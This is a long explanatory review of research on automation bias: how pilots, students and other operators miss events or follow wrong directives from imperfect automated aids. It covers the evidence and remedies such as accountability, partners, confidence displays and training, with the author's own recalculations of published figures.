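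Mosier's broader explanation is that a glass cockpit demands a different kind of judgement from early aircraft. Early pilots judged height and distance by looking at the ground, and their judgements were good if they matched the world outside. She calls this correspondence. A pilot of a modern airliner usually can't look at an engine or, in cloud, at the ground, and has to judge whether the displayed readings are consistent with each other and with the situation. She calls this coherence. It takes deliberate analysis, but designers have made the displays pictorial and easy to take in at a glance, which encourages quick, intuitive judgements.

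She illustrates the danger with the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered "–33", but the system was in a mode in which that entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft hit a mountain. The instruments were working and no aid had given wrong advice. To catch the error, the pilots would have had to notice that a familiar-looking number meant something else in that mode.

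In a 2007 experiment that Mosier describes, conflicting information made pilots take longer over a diagnosis, consult more sources and double-check more often. Time pressure made their search significantly less thorough, so they missed relevant information and their diagnoses became less accurate. Since pilots do respond to inconsistencies they notice, the unanimous fire response is harder to explain as a general habit of ignoring instruments. A fire warning also creates time pressure, which may be enough to cut the search short.

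### What the fire study cannot establish

The 1998 study had few pilots, so their unanimity doesn't show that every pilot would shut down the engine. If one pilot in ten would have kept it running, all 20 pilots in a group would still have shut it down about 12% of the time.

The study also had only one event that could produce a commission error, so its results can't separate the effect of an automated message from the effect of the word "fire". Pilots rehearse engine fires so that they will respond without much deliberation, and a false report from a human colleague might have produced the same shutdown. Adding a wrong directive about something less urgent, such as moving fuel between tanks, would have given the experimenters some idea of how far the result extended.

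The study's most important limitation is that every pilot flew with automation, so it can't show how many errors the automation caused. Skitka and her colleagues addressed this gap by comparing students who had an automated aid with students who didn't. The 1998 study mainly tested the effect of accountability. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, reported that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

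### Does a recommendation mislead more than plain information?

Pilots had to infer the action from the fire warning, while the electronic checklist specified it. If specifying the action makes automation bias worse, designers could reduce the bias with aids that describe the situation and leave the choice to the pilot.

In a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, pilots replanned a flight around bad weather using a computer that offered different amounts of help. With the least help, the pilot sketched a route and the computer worked out the consequences. With the most, the computer proposed a complete route without being asked. When the proposed route was poor, pilots who received it were more likely to choose it than pilots who had sketched their own.

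A pilot can notice every fact on the screen and still make this mistake. Planning a route from a blank map requires thinking of several routes and comparing them, whereas someone given a finished route mainly has to decide whether anything is wrong with it. A mediocre route may pass that test because the pilot never thinks of the better one. Telling people to verify the recommendation may not help, since they might verify it carefully and still not look for alternatives.

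In Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 study, pilots had to decide more quickly, this time about how to respond to ice. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tailplane can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, but the two kinds of stall need nearly opposite responses. Lowering the nose and adding power helps with a stalled wing but can make a stalled tailplane worse. The study compared a status display, which showed pilots where the ice was, with a command display, which showed them what to do about it.

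| Help available to the pilot | Share of icing encounters that ended in a stall |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Accurate aid | 18% |
| Inaccurate aid | 89% |

Because some encounters took place without an aid, pilots' performance with and without one can be compared, which was not possible in the fire study. Inaccurate aids made pilots do far worse than they would have done on their own. The gap of 59 percentage points is very large, although the percentages are less precise than the number of encounters might suggest, because encounters with the same pilot are not independent.

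The table also allows a rough estimate of how accurate such an aid must be to do more good than harm. Write *a* for the share of encounters in which it is accurate. The overall stall rate with the aid is then

18*a* + 89(1 − *a*) per cent,

which falls below the unaided 30% only when *a* is above about 0.83. An aid that was right four times out of five would therefore cause more stalls than it prevented. The estimate assumes that pilots would rely on the aid equally at any level of accuracy, whereas they would probably become warier of a poor one. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, puts the corresponding threshold at about 75% for aids that help air traffic controllers detect conflicts between aircraft. The exact value will vary with the task, because it depends on how well people do alone and how badly a wrong answer misleads them.

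Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information harmed pilots' performance more when a display presented it as a command than as a status. They suggested that designers should prefer status displays unless an aid is perfectly reliable. But McGuirl and Sarter did not find this difference when they returned to the icing task in 2006.

The failure to replicate it may reflect chance in either study. There is also reason to expect little difference in this task. Once a trained pilot believes that the ice is on the tailplane, the correct response follows almost immediately, so a wrong status display leads to the same wrong action as a wrong recommendation, with one extra step. In flight planning, a description of the weather leaves many possible routes, and a recommendation removes most of the work of finding them. Information without a recommendation may therefore protect people only when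 it leaves them something substantial to decide. Layton, Smith and McCoy's result fits that explanation, and so does the fire warning, which nominally only gave information but which every pilot obeyed.

### Degrees of automation

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey looked for a general pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis, which statistically combined results from earlier studies. They arranged systems by degree of automation, which rises as a machine takes over later stages of a task or does more of the work at each stage. Wickens gives the example of a collision-avoidance aid. At the low end, it displays all nearby aircraft or only the most threatening one. Further up, it offers the pilot a choice between climbing and turning left. At the high end, it orders the pilot to climb or carries out the climb itself.

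In the combined results, a higher degree of automation went with better performance when the automation worked and worse performance when it failed. Wickens sums this up as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls". People also tended to have less situation awareness at higher degrees of automation, which he thinks explains the poor response to failures. He acknowledges that this effect was weak, though statistically significant, and that a correlation doesn't show the loss of awareness caused the worse performance.

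An experiment at the University of Michigan shows the pattern in more detail. Participants had to get a simulated space-station robot arm past hazards to a target, which was difficult because they had to combine three camera views. One group steered by hand without help, a second followed an orange guidance line on the screen, and a third watched an autopilot follow the line. Participants practiced for several hours and then completed six trials with perfect automation. The experimenters then gave the system wrong coordinates, so that the line led into a table. A separate warning of nearby hazards failed at the same time.

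On the normal trials, people performed best with the autopilot, next best with the guidance line and worst with manual control. On the failure trial, people with the autopilot did worst, measured by collisions with the table and entries into forbidden zones. Those with the guidance line did nearly as well as those without help. This supports the claim that people handle a failure better when they still do part of the task themselves.

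It is weaker evidence about recommendations, however. Wickens classifies the line as support for situation awareness, but a line that shows where to steer is close to a command display. The larger difference between the groups was that one moved the arm and the other watched it move. The experiment therefore mainly compares a decision aid with supervisory control, and its result may be closer to the case of the unwatched engine gauges than to that of the false fire warning.

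In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged the general pattern, arguing that a trade-off found mostly in simplified laboratory tasks need not appear in complex workplaces. They reported that they had not found it among professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and their colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested their claim. The claim is about what happens when automation fails, so a fair test has to compare how people with more and less automation handle failures under similar conditions. Such a test is hard to arrange in a realistic control room, where several operators share the work and many systems interact.

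The pattern is plausible, but the dispute leaves open how widely it applies. If most of the experiments in a meta-analysis used novices, short sessions and one obvious failure, combining them gives a more precise answer about those conditions, not necessarily about others. Even where the pattern holds, how much to automate still depends, as with the icing aids, on how often the automation fails and how much it helps the rest of the time.

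### Displaying confidence and making checks easier

McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 study did not replicate the difference between displays, but it did find a benefit from showing pilots a confidence value for the icing aid that changed from case to case. These pilots used the aid better and had fewer stalls than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.

An overall error rate can help people decide how much to check, but not which answers to check. Suppose that an aid gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and a pilot has time to check 20. Checking 20 at random will catch two errors on average. If the aid marks 20 answers as doubtful and nine of the ten errors are among them, checking those 20 will catch nine. The pilot does no extra work and relies on the aid just as often. Whether a check is worth the effort then depends on the individual answer rather than on a single error rate for the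 whole machine.

The benefit of showing confidence values depends on the aid reporting low confidence when it is wrong. The tenth error in that example becomes more dangerous because the display gives the pilot a reason not to look for it. A confidence value also comes from the automation, and pilots can rely on it instead of checking other information. If the false fire warning had shown 99% confidence, the pilots would have had one more apparent sign that the fire was real.

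Another approach is to make checking quicker by putting the relevant evidence beside the recommendation. Wickens describes research in which an aid recommended ways to keep aircraft apart to 48 people with air traffic control experience. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid directed one aircraft into the path of another. Controllers normally see traffic from above, as on a map, which makes relative altitudes hard to picture. Half of the participants also had a side view of the same traffic, so they could see where a recommended climb would lead.

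Performance fell sharply when the aid first failed, but much less among participants who had the side view. They also did slightly better when the aid was correct, and correctly answered more questions about the state of the airspace. Unlike a confidence value, the side view did not depend on the aid detecting its own error. The research did not test the failure of an aid that only gave information, so it can't show whether a recommendation with good evidence beside it is as safe as no recommendation.

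## The same events with and without an aid: Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students the same simulated flights, but gave only half of them a computer aid, to find out how many errors such an aid causes. Skitka's final report to NASA describes this experiment in more detail, and also describes three further studies of why people follow an aid that is wrong.

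### The flight task

The students' screen had four quadrants. In one, they continuously used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft aligned with a moving circle. In another, a square representing the aircraft crossed a map, and they pressed one of two buttons whenever it reached a red or blue marker. A third quadrant showed the gauges. When a pointer entered a red zone, the student had to press that gauge's button, or a reset button if three pointers entered their red zones at once. The gauges returned to normal after ten seconds even if the student had not responded.

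The fourth quadrant was for the automated monitoring aid, which announced these events and recommended what to do about them. There were 100 events over eight flights, which lasted about 67 minutes in all. The aid gave a correct directive for 88 events. It gave no message for six, so students could make up to six omission errors. For the other six, it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, so students could also make up to six commission errors. The aid was therefore 88% reliable, almost the same as the more reliable automation in the 1993 gauge experiment.

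The experimenters warned students that the aid could miss events and give faulty directives, and told them that the other instruments were always right. Everyone who had the aid still remembered afterwards that the gauges were accurate. Because the students knew that the gauge was right whenever it disagreed with the aid, their errors are easier to judge than those of the pilots in the fire study, who could argue that ignoring a real fire was dangerous.

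### Missed events and wrong directives

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (about 3%). Both groups had the same displays and the same manual work, so the aid, rather than a dull task or careless students, made people miss events they would otherwise have noticed.

Skitka concludes that the errors are specific to automated settings and do not come from "a general tendency toward complacency", by which she means an inattentiveness that people would show with or without a machine. Under the working definition that Parasuraman and Manzey later adopted, complacency means watching the gauges too little because an aid is monitoring them. Her result is good evidence for complacency in that sense.

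Thackray and Touchstone had found almost no such gap among students who only had to watch for conflicts and had 90 seconds to notice each one. Skitka's students also had to steer and follow a map, and they had ten seconds to notice a problem on a gauge. This difference in results would be expected if an aid does most harm when other work competes for attention and there is little time to notice a problem.

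The students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or about 65%, but they varied widely. Of the 39 students whose results Skitka reports, 18 followed at least five, and three followed one or none.

These commission errors have no unaided group for comparison, which can be a serious problem when the task is hard. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians' judgements with and without an AI system on cases that the system got wrong. Clinicians were right 50% of the time with the system and 62% of the time alone, so they would have made many of the errors anyway. The problem is much smaller in the flight task, because a student without the aid would have had little reason to press the button for a gauge that was plainly normal. Most of the 3.92 errors therefore probably came from the directives.

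In her discussion, Skitka writes that students with the aid had a "65% accuracy rate" on the unannounced events, but they missed an average of 2.44 out of six, which is an accuracy rate of 59%. She seems to have confused this rate with the 65% of wrong directives that students followed. Aviation Today's account of the journal article says that students missed 41% of the events and followed 65% of the wrong directives, which agrees with the averages in the NASA report.

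### A better score overall

Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that students without an automated aid outperformed students with a very but not perfectly reliable one. The students without the aid did much better when the aid failed, but those with it did better over all 100 events. Accounts of the experiment often leave out this overall result.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it | Difference |
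|---|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 | −6.19 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The middle row is the total minus the ordinary events. With the aid, participants gave about 11.2 more correct responses where it worked and about 6.2 fewer where it failed. If all mistakes are equally serious, the aid was clearly worth having. It stops being worth having once a mistake where the aid fails is about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on an ordinary event.

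The result also depends on how often the aid fails. It gained about 0.127 correct responses for each ordinary event and lost about 0.516 for each failure. With equal costs, the gains and losses balance when about 20% of events are failures:

0.127 × 0.80 ≈ 0.516 × 0.20.

Suppose instead that an aid failed on only 1% of events and students behaved as they did in the experiment. The aid would then do more harm than good only if a mistake on one of its failures were more than about 24 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. A difference that large is quite possible. An aid for reading X-rays might prevent many trivial oversights and still do net harm if it occasionally led to a missed tumour.

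These calculations assume that people behave the same way however often the aid fails, which is unlikely. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) summarised earlier findings that people depend less on an aid as its reliability falls. Below about 75%, though, they may keep depending on it even when they would do better to ignore it. In the paper's own experiments, student pilots complied less with traffic alerts when more of the alerts were false. Skitka's students would probably also have relied less on an aid that failed more often, and so lost less on each failure. That would put the break-even point somewhat above 20%.

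With a more reliable aid, the estimate could instead be too high. If failures became so rare that students stopped checking altogether, they would lose nearly one correct response for each failure instead of about half of one. At a failure rate of 1%, the break-even ratio would then fall from 24 to about 13.

### How the scoring affects the trade-off

The calculation also assumes that scores on ordinary and unannounced events are comparable, and there is good reason to doubt that. Students had to give the correct response to get an ordinary event right, but any response to an unannounced event, even pressing the wrong button, counted as noticing it. The effect of this leniency is visible among the students without the aid, who scored 97% on the six unannounced events and only 82% on the other 88, even though the two kinds of event were no different to them.

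The events with wrong directives favoured the unaided students even more. The only error the experimenters scored on these events was following the aid's directive, which students without an aid could not do. The unaided students therefore seem to have received six points that they could not lose. Full marks on all 12 failures, minus their 0.18 missed events, is 11.82, almost exactly the 11.83 in the table.

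If the unaided students had got these 12 events right only as often as ordinary ones, they would have scored about 9.8 instead of 11.83. The aid's failures would then have reduced correct responses by about 4.2. A mistake on a failure would have to be about 2.7 times as harmful as an ordinary one to cancel the gains, and if both were equally harmful, the aid would remain worthwhile until about 27% of events were failures. But this correction favors the aid too much, because stricter scoring would also have lowered the aided students' score on the unannounced events. The best estimate probably lies between the two sets of figures. The correction doesn't affect the comparison of missed events, 2.44 against 0.18, because the same lenient standard applied to both groups' responses to those events.

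Skitka points out that students with the aid performed almost exactly at its level of reliability, with 88.67 correct responses against its 88. The near match is a coincidence, because the students did not simply follow the aid. If they had, they would have got all 88 ordinary events right and none of the aid's failures. They made about five mistakes on ordinary events and dealt correctly with almost six failures.

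Students with the aid also did not track the moving circle significantly better than the others, and the two groups found the task about equally difficult and reported equal effort. If the aided students looked at the gauges less, they don't seem to have put the attention they saved into tracking.

### Who followed the aid

On average, students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They estimated that about 82% of its directives were correct, when the true figure was about 94%. This is evidence against the explanation that they followed the aid because they overestimated it.

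Some of the students' other answers did correlate with their errors. Students who felt that the aid helped them respond accurately followed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.59), as did those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the events (0.66). These correlations are fairly strong for a questionnaire, and they fit the idea that people share responsibility with a machine. However, the students answered after the flights, so someone who had let the aid do the monitoring might simply have been describing accurately what had happened.

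The same doubt applies to the students' estimates of the aid's reliability. Students who thought it gave more inappropriate directives followed fewer of them. (Skitka at one point reverses this result, writing that those who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors.) Distrust may have led these students to check the gauges, or they may have been checking already, caught more of the aid's mistakes and so rated it lower.

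It's also unclear how much checking the students should have done. They took part for course credit, and pressing a wrong button had no consequences outside the experiment. Only six of the aid's 94 directives were wrong, so most checks would have found no error. For someone with little at stake, following the aid may have been a reasonable way to save effort. A pilot would not have that excuse, which makes it harder to predict a pilot's behaviour from a student's.

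### Putting the aid and the gauge side by side

The flight task recorded only button presses, so it could not show whether a student who followed a wrong directive had failed to look at the gauge or had looked and discounted it.

Skitka tried to separate these two possibilities with written scenarios in which nobody had to look for anything. She told students what the computer recommended and what the gauges showed, checked that they understood both, then told them how reliable each source was and asked what they would do. If people discount gauges in favour of computers, they should still prefer the computer here, but the preference should disappear if they normally go wrong because they fail to look.

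In the first study, 70 students imagined flying a two-engined aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off. The gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, which varied in how often the computer was correct (50%, 80% or 90% of the time), how often the gauges were correct (the same three rates), and whether the nearest airport was close or far. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges, so a student with no preference would average zero.

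The average across all students was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, whether it was the computer or the gauges. When the two were equally reliable, students leaned slightly towards the computer, but not significantly. The distance to the airport made no difference.

The average hides some variation, because students' individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33 instead of zero. Skitka takes this as a sign that some people systematically favour gauges and others favour computers. The study's design suggests a milder interpretation, because the computer and the gauges were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices. A student who always followed the more reliable source, and chose the computer whenever the two were equal, would follow the computer 12 times and the gauges six times, for a score of exactly +0.33. Choosing the gauges in those six cases gives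 −0.33. So the two clusters may consist largely of students who followed the better source when there was one and differed only in how they broke ties, which is a much weaker preference than one that makes a person reject better evidence.

Skitka also gave the students personality questionnaires. The more closed-minded students in this study followed the computer somewhat more often, with a correlation of 0.26. But she had tested many traits, and the other two studies each found a link with a different trait instead, a pattern that chance could easily produce.

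### A preference for acting

Both sources in the aircraft scenario recommended turning off an engine. In the flight task, the aid always recommended action, while the gauges often indicated that none was needed. Students might therefore have followed the wrong directives because they preferred acting to waiting, whether or not the advice came from a computer. Skitka designed two more studies to test this by changing which source recommended action.

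She asked 69 students to imagine driving home late in a car with an on-board computer. For half of them, the computer warned that the engine had no oil pressure and told them to stop, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the problem and the computer found nothing wrong. The imagined neighbourhood was either safe or dangerous.

On average, the students again showed no preference for the computer, with a mean score of −0.01. They did prefer whichever source told them to stop, but only when the neighbourhood was safe.

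In the third scenario, 61 students supervised a nuclear reactor. Either the computer or the gauges showed that the core was overheating, while the other showed that all was well. An emergency shutdown would cut off electricity to thousands of people for hours. In half the cases, leaving an overheating reactor running could release radioactivity and endanger the public.

The mean score was 0.04, again close to zero. When the computer recommended a shutdown, the mean was 0.36, so students followed the computer in about 68% of choices. When the gauges indicated a shutdown, the mean was −0.38, so students followed the gauges in about 69%. They were about equally willing to shut down the reactor whichever source indicated it. They were more willing when public health was at risk, but still somewhat preferred a shutdown when it wasn't.

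Skitka calls this an action bias, which may be too harsh. Stopping a car on a safe street does little harm compared with ruining an engine, and cutting off electricity for a few hours is better than exposing people to radiation. In both scenarios, students reasonably became more willing to act when acting did less harm or inaction was more dangerous.

Whether they went too far depends on how common such faults are, which the scenarios did not specify. When two independent and equally reliable sources contradict each other, their evidence cancels out, and the chance of a fault is the same as it was without them. If a reactor really overheated in only one such case in a thousand, a shutdown would be justified only if a release of radioactivity were about a thousand times worse than a power cut. Some people would accept that trade and others would not, but it's hard to call either choice a bias.

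The preference for acting could still explain why students followed some of the wrong directives in the flight task, but not all of them. Skitka mentions students who should have pressed the reset button but followed a directive to press a different one, so they would have had to act either way. She doesn't report how common these errors were. The preference also can't explain the omission errors, where the gauges showed that action was needed but the aid gave no prompt. A preference for acting should have made students more likely to respond.

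### Failing to look or discounting

Across the three scenarios, 200 students showed no preference, on average, for a computer over gauges when they could see both. Skitka concludes that people in the flight task followed wrong directives mostly because they acted before checking the other instruments. On this view, commission and omission errors have much the same cause. A student who relies on the aid to report events does not check the gauges, whether or not the aid reports one.

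The reasoning is sound, though limited. If students had a settled belief that computers are more accurate than gauges, it should have shown up in at least one of the three studies. Students also had less reason to discount the gauges in the flight task than in the scenarios, because the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right.

But the scenarios removed time pressure, the competing work of steering, and the experience of working with an aid that was usually right, as well as the need to look. They also gave each source's reliability as a percentage that changed from one question to the next. A student answering a series of such questions could easily guess that the percentages were what mattered. Few people in a cockpit or a hospital have two such percentages to compare, and someone who weighs evidence well on paper may still defer to a machine during a busy task.

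Aviation Today suggests one way this could happen. A pilot who has not been following developments closely may suspect that he has missed something before he suspects that the machine is wrong. He would look at the gauge and then discount it because he doubts himself, not because he trusts computers in general. A student reading a scenario has no reason to feel that he has missed something.

The scenarios also could not test whether people look at information without taking it in. Students had to answer questions about what both sources indicated before choosing, so they all knew that the sources disagreed. In the flight task, by contrast, a student might have glanced at a gauge and seen the reading the aid had led him to expect rather than the actual one.

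Even with an average near zero, a minority of people might follow a computer against better evidence, if others lean the opposite way. In the reactor study, individual scores were spread fairly evenly from one extreme to the other. Part of this spread comes from the preference for acting, since the computer called for a shutdown for half the students and the gauges did for the other half.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites earlier work by Skitka and her colleagues suggesting that some people discount information that contradicts a computer's recommendation. In that work, all the information was easily accessible, and a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted whether people complied with recommendations that contradicted it. In a later study the link was weak. According to the 2026 paper, Skitka's team explained that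 such beliefs matter most when the evidence is already at hand, while attention and effort matter more when people have to go and get it. If so, both failing to look and discounting can occur, and the setting determines which is more common.

They also argue that the two faults differ morally. An operator who does not look is negligent, while one who looks and still defers to the machine has handed over a judgement it was their duty to make. The scenarios suggest that negligence is the more common fault, at least among students with clear instructions.

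An experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gives some further support to this view. Participants from the US Military Academy and the general public made an identification by themselves before they saw an AI system's recommendation. The rates at which they then abandoned their own answer for incorrect advice were only 9.0% and 3.9% in the two samples. These figures are not directly comparable with the 65% in the flight task, because the tasks and the methods of counting differ, and people who have committed themselves to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Still, we would expect low rates if people seldom give up a judgement they have formed from the evidence.

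Someone who checks and notices an error may still not correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The first result suggests that saving effort affects whether people correct errors, as well as whether they look for them. The second suggests that attitudes to the machine matter more than one would expect from Skitka's scenarios.

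Skitka's explanation therefore remains an inference from what people chose on paper. A direct test requires a record of which information people consult before they follow an aid, and later experiments with a simulated space station provided one.

People did not discount contrary evidence when they saw it, which Skitka considered the most encouraging result of the whole programme. She thought that discounting would be very difficult or even impossible to correct, whereas if people merely failed to look, designers could make the gauges as conspicuous as the aid, and trainers could teach people to check. Training is the less certain remedy, because her students already knew that the aid made mistakes and the gauges did not, and this knowledge had not been enough to make them look.

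## Accountability, a second person and training as remedies

Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues also tested stronger remedies than warning people that the aid could be wrong. They held people accountable for their performance, gave them a partner, and trained them specifically to check the aid.

### Making people answerable

Accountability here means expecting to have to justify one's actions to someone. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues proposed it as a "debiasing" measure in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996).

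In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) studied 181 students and varied what they were held accountable for. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their responses checked the aid more and made fewer omission and commission errors. Students accountable for their speed or tracking did not show these improvements.

The students answerable for tracking also knew they would be judged, and this didn't make them check the aid. This rules out the explanation that people behave better whenever they know they will be judged. So an organisation that holds its staff accountable for how quickly they handle a machine's recommendations may get no extra checking from them.

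But the students who improved may have been responding to the goal they were given rather than to the prospect of justifying themselves. Someone with a joystick, a map and several gauges has to decide what to attend to, and being told "you will answer for your accuracy" makes accuracy the priority. A specific goal can raise effort even if nobody asks about the result afterwards. If this explanation is right, telling students that accuracy mattered most would have worked just as well.

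The best evidence against this explanation is that students accountable for overall performance improved without a specific goal. The evidence isn't conclusive, because much of the job consisted of responding correctly to events, so "overall performance" may have meant nearly the same to them as "accuracy". To separate the two explanations, experimenters would have to give people the same goals with and without the prospect of having to justify their conduct.

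By contrast, the 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in an analysis they had not planned.

The experimenters did not decide which pilots would feel accountable, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the one between groups of students. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without either causing the other. Pilots may also have described themselves as accountable because they remembered checking carefully. Even if feeling accountable does make pilots check more, the study didn't show how to produce that feeling, since the attempt to impose accountability made no detectable difference.

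The student and pilot results need not conflict. Students taking part for course credit have almost nothing at stake, so any accountability is a large change for them. Pilots already answer to an airline and a licensing authority, and may bring that sense of accountability into the simulator, so adding an interview with an experimenter might change little. The 1998 study also had few pilots, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

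Later experiments give accountability some support, but they are small. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 undergraduates identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors than those with the better one, but only when they were not held accountable. If the experimenters divided the students evenly, only about 13 had each combination of aid and accountability. The result is also ambiguous, because accountable students may have done better with the less reliable aid or worse with the more reliable one.

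León, Chiou and Wilkins, in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, asked 40 people to manage resources together with an AI agent, and told half of them to expect to justify their strategy. The accountable participants shared more with the agent. Accountability can therefore change how people work with an AI system, but sharing resources with it is quite different from catching its mistakes.

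If a machine is much better at a task than its supervisor, accountability may also do harm, because a supervisor who fears blame may overrule the machine when it would have been wiser to leave it alone. A test of accountability should therefore count the correct recommendations that people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

### A second person at the controls

Airliners have two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka and her colleagues wanted to know whether a partner would also catch the automation's mistakes. A partner might help, because people often do simple, familiar tasks better in company (social facilitation). But a partner might not help, because people also tend to make less effort in a group than alone (social loafing). Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people working in groups of three thought of only 75%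 as many uses for a common object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when watching a screen for brief flashes.

She recruited 144 students and compared 48 who flew alone with 48 pairs. They did the flight task from her earlier experiment, this time over four flights. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

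The experimenters randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the pilot, who steered with the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot had 75 two-digit multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring the gauges and the map.

Skitka and colleagues (2000) reported in *Automation bias and errors* that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong directives. Across all the conditions, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six directives.

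In the earlier experiment, students with the aid missed about 41% of unannounced events. If two such students watched the same gauges and their lapses were unrelated, then as a rough estimate both would miss an event only 17% of the time (0.41 × 0.41). With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a drop from 41% to 17%, but it could easily have failed to detect a benefit of half an error. The result therefore shows that a partner was much less useful than a second independent monitor would have been, but not that a partner was useless.

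Social loafing is only one possible reason the co-pilots didn't help more. They were also doing arithmetic, and the 1993 gauge experiments had shown that people monitor automation poorly when other work competes for their attention. A co-pilot who noticed a problem also had to get the pilot to press the button in time. Someone whose only task was watching the gauges might have helped much more.

*Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) reports a parallel study of 48 professional pilots, in which the errors appeared again. Crews in this study also remembered signs of an engine fire that had not been there, so having a colleague in the next seat did not reliably correct even a false memory. According to Skitka's report to NASA, the simulation used only two-person crews, with no comparable pilots flying alone. If so, the study shows that trained crews are still prone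 to automation bias, but it can't show how much worse each pilot would have done alone.

### Social loafing with people and robots

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) provides a better test of social loafing because the experimenters varied whether partners expected to be judged individually. In two experiments, participants did several tasks at once, including monitoring and cross-checking an automated system, either alone or with a partner. The experimenters told some partners that only the team's performance would count, and told others to expect feedback on their own performance.

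Partners who expected no individual feedback cross-checked significantly less than people working alone, and each found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. Together they performed no better than one person. Partners who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, and together they performed better than one person.

A loss of 25% can cancel the benefit of a second person. Suppose someone working alone catches eight failures in nine. If two people working together each catch a quarter fewer, each will catch six in nine and miss one in three. If they miss failures independently, both will miss a given failure 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the time, so the pair will catch eight in nine, the same as one person working alone. Had neither slackened, the pair would have missed only one failure in 81.

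The feedback condition was in effect a form of accountability, and it worked where Skitka's pairing of students had not. It held each person accountable for their own monitoring, much as the more successful conditions in the student accountability experiment held students accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Two people who sign off the same decision with no record of what each checked are closer to the partners who slackened.

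People might put in less effort when they work with a machine, as they do with a human partner. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested this with 42 students who inspected pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except inside a small window that students moved with the mouse, so the program could record how much of each board they inspected and for how long.

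In one half of the experiment, students inspected boards for defects by themselves. In the other half, students received boards that an industrial robot arm had supposedly already inspected, with red marks around the defects, and had to find any that the robot had missed. The robot's marks were perfect for the first 240 boards, but it missed five defects among the last 80.

Students with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while students working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered almost all of the boards' surface, took their time and reported making a great effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students with the robot kept up the physical search but paid less attention to what they uncovered. This would be another case of looking but not seeing, and it would make loafing hard to detect from outside, for example by checking how long someone spent on each board.

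The lower detection rate is clear, but it could have causes other than social loafing. Students working alone had to find all 24 defects in every 80 boards, while students working with the robot saw no unmarked defects until after the 240th board. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, even when they work alone. Testing lone inspectors with equally rare defects would show how much of the gap came from rarity. The researchers also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one on working with robots and one on visual inspection, so students with different interests may have signed up for each.

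Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Cymek and colleagues describe an experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who learned that the first made almost no errors checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone. Reliable automation has a very similar effect. In another experiment they describe, people put cotton balls into gift bags alone, with a person or with a robot. Their output did not differ measurably, though those with the robot tended to report the least effort.

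The best remedy depends on whether inspectors miss defects mainly because of social loafing or because defects are rare. Individual feedback should help with loafing, but if rarity is the cause, inspectors may need to see defects more often.

### Telling people to check, and telling them why

Skitka's experiment with pairs also tested two kinds of instruction. All the students heard the same warning about the aid as in the earlier experiment. The experimenters then gave three groups of crews different training.

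| Training | Average number of wrong directives followed, out of six | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Students *could* verify the aid's directives | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| Students *must* verify them | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| Students must verify them, and learned about omission and commission errors | 2.59 | 1.72 |

The third group learned about people's tendency to rely too much on decision aids, the two kinds of error this causes, and how to prevent them. These students followed about a third fewer wrong directives than those with ordinary training. The training made no significant difference to omission errors.

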